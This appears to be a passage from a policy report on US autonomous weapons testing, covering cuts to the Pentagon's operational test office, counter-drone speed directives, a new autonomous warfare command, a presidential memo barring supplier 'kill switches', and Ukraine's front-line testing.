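Congress does not learn of some of the riskiest decisions through waiver notices. If a force moves an unmodified weapon to a forest, or uses an exempt weapon to defend a base, there is probably no senior review to waive, and so no waiver to report.

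### Cuts to the test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed the fielding of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractors' staff support within seven days.

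The staffing and oversight figures below come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and the budget figures from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Posts for land warfare | 19 (May 2025) | 4 (June 2025), then 5 (January 2026) |
| Weapon programmes on the oversight list | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |
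| Total budget | $336.1 million (2026) | $112.4 million (requested for 2027) |
| Operational testing | $151.5 million (2026) | $101.4 million (requested for 2027) |
| Live-fire testing | $108.1 million (2026) | $11.0 million (requested for 2027) |

Military Times reports an original staff of 82 civilians, while an August 2026 letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives 126 posts.

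The requested budget is two-thirds smaller, but not all of the cut affects targeting models. Most of it falls on live-fire testing, which measures how well vehicles survive hits and how much damage munitions do, and on a budget line for test activities and analyses that would lose all of its $76.5 million. Operational testing, which would show whether a model works in a forest, would lose a third. Congress hasn't agreed to these cuts. It gave the Pentagon's test office nearly as much for 2026 as it had in 2025, and in January the lawmakers behind the spending bill praised the office's value in preventing "catastrophic failure", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026).

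GAO found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Its remaining staff reported taking on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed them. Anyone checking whether a forest lies outside a weapon's tested conditions needs those data. Much of GAO's evidence is the staff's account of their workload. GAO did not trace any weapon's failure to the cuts, though they may be too recent for it to do so.

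The directive requires a programme to test its autonomous weapons even if it drops off the office's oversight list. But the office approves test plans only for major programmes and those it has chosen to oversee. In February 2026 its list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route called the middle tier, according to the letter from members of Congress. Staff told GAO they feared that the military services could use that route to avoid some operational tests.

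The public has also lost a source of information. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also covered the removal. An earlier annual report recorded the gaps in the Patriot's testing after the losses of 2003.

### Orders for speed in 2026

In a memo dated 28 September 2026, Hegseth told officials to treat any delay in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo also orders a single approval process for the department, which is meant to cut the wait for permission to run a "tested, validated" system from months to days or weeks. That wording could protect against hasty approval, but it doesn't specify where the tests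 took place. The department's counter-drone task force will also keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments, which could spare a base from repeating work done elsewhere. But unless each entry records the conditions it covers, an assessment from a desert airfield could be applied to a port full of gulls and small boats.

Under Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, officials must also record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Vincent reported that a corrected copy, dated 5 November, dropped a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular Pentagon lawyer. Nobody has to record the risk of sending a base a weapon that no one has tested there.

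The Pentagon's new instruction on mission software, which took effect on 8 September, aims to speed up development while adding safeguards. It encourages developers to write code with AI. A human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Military organisations must also check an AI system's performance against benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring it in use. This monitoring could catch an unmodified model that starts to fail in snow, provided someone labels enough images taken in snow to measure its performance.

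The largest change is Autonomous Warfare Command, a new four-star headquarters. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes it as meant to make up for an acquisition system that lags behind technology. Its mission is to rapidly build and sustain cheap uncrewed weapons and keep adapting them. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, and its planners must confer with Congress on its acquisition powers by the end of 2026.

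A command that serves every theatre could keep one record of where each model works, which no brigade can do alone. But if it also buys the weapons and is responsible for fielding them quickly, it will be judging its own work. The directive assigns the detailed duties of testing and monitoring to the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. The rewritten directive would have to add the new command to that list if the command is to own weapons.

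### Could a supplier's built-in limit survive?

The company that trained a model often knows best where it fails, and could build in limits of its own. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, makes that harder by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American troops depend on. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

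The clause follows a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz draw on their government experience to assess the memorandum. Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, reads the clause as a ban on "kill switches".

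The memorandum forbids companies to "materially modify" a system without the government's knowledge and approval, but it is unclear whether that condition also applies to the ban on disabling one. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies the condition to all the prohibited actions, so a company could keep a way to disable a system if the government had agreed. No official interpretation appears to be public, so the table below is inferred from the text.

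| Limit | Who controls it after delivery | Would it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier can switch the model off remotely | Supplier | Almost certainly not |
| The model expires unless the supplier renews it | Supplier | Only if the government can renew it without the supplier |
| The weapon checks its camera, the light and the snow, and the government can change the settings | Government | Probably |
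| The contract forbids use outside tested conditions | Nobody, in a technical sense | The clause doesn't forbid it, but Pentagon contract policy may |

Suppliers probably can't use a contract term to restrict a model to tested conditions, because in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring them to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Using a model in untested conditions isn't unlawful in itself.

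The reference to adversaries creates a further difficulty. If a drone breaks off its attack whenever it loses its satellite signal, an enemy with a jammer can prevent its use. A strict reader could object to that safeguard even if the government had designed it. But the memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A limit that the government controls and can adjust fits that definition well. Suppliers who want their limits to last should therefore give the government the controls and the test results behind them.

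### Ukraine's updates and front-line tests

The war in Ukraine is the best-known case of weapons changing faster than formal testing can follow. By most accounts, drone makers there updated radios and software within weeks, sometimes days, to keep up with changes in Russian jamming. There seems to be no public count of how many of those updates altered a targeting model.

A weapon's performance can fall quickly even when nobody has changed the weapon. In March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee that the American Excalibur guided shell hit its targets about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6 percent after six weeks of Russian adaptation. Patt's figures are a summary without published data. Excalibur steers by satellite signals and has no targeting model. If the fall was steady, a test after 30 days would have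 found a hit rate of about 24 percent. With tests every 90 days, the first would have come about seven weeks after the rate reached 6 percent.

Much of Ukraine's testing happens at the front. Under a scheme called Test in Ukraine, which the state-backed technology group Brave1 announced in 2025, foreign companies send a weapon and train Ukrainian troops online, and the troops try it in combat and report back. This is validation in the intended environment, but it is hard to learn from because the public doesn't know how many trials there are or what counts as a pass.

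The best-known result is from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), which reports that drones that can guide themselves to a target succeed about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones that need constant manual control. Most of that gain comes from overcoming jamming and pilot error on the way to a target a person has already chosen. These success rates don't measure how often software picks the wrong object.

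Front-line trials are poorly suited to measuring the risk to bystanders. Few civilians remain along much of the front, so even a model with a high false-alarm rate would have few chances to hit one. If a drone using that model followed a retreating enemy into a city, its users could infer little about the danger to traffic there from its success at the front. Ukraine's experience is good evidence that quick, informal tests can keep weapons hitting their intended targets, but it provides almost no evidence about whether such tests protect bystanders.

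### Losing to delay or to untested weapons

Supporters of speed argue that a limit only the careful side follows helps its adversary. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months and must account for what adversaries are doing. Delay has also killed people. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after a Scud killed 28 soldiers there, though that delay was caused by shipping and a vague warning, not testing.

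The argument that limits on use cannot be enforced is strongest where jamming cuts the link to the operator. Most compromises allow a weapon whose targeting is in doubt to stay in use as long as a person approves each target, which is impossible under heavy jamming. A force that insisted on approval would lose the use of the weapon in the conditions that justified making it autonomous. It could instead allow autonomous attacks for a few hours in a strip of ground that it had recently checked for civilians. After launch, the weapon would need only a map and a clock to stay within those limits. The strip would have to be narrower to allow for navigation errors, and an enemy could still move outside it.

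Opponents of the cuts answer that untested weapons fail the troops who carry them. Congress created the operational test office in 1983, with a Senate vote of 91 to 5, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that the 2025 order will send soldiers into combat with badly vetted equipment. Even former defence officials who thought the order might speed up fielding warned that it could remove critical independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

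Horowitz, who helped update the directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first when it deploys weapons. That is plausible for errors the military has its own interest in preventing, such as missing tanks or hitting friendly aircraft. Self-interest gives less protection to civilians on a bus, because their deaths may not affect the outcome of a battle and may never appear in the military's records.

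A force that lacks time for a full test can usually still run a partial one. It may take weeks to see enough enemy tanks, but in a day or two a drone over a busy road near the front could record the 299 independent, error-free trials needed to bound the false-alarm rate at 1 percent. In a city where targets are rare, that bound would still be far too loose to allow attacks without an operator's approval. But if the model failed even this short test, its commander would have a clear reason to keep it from firing on its own.
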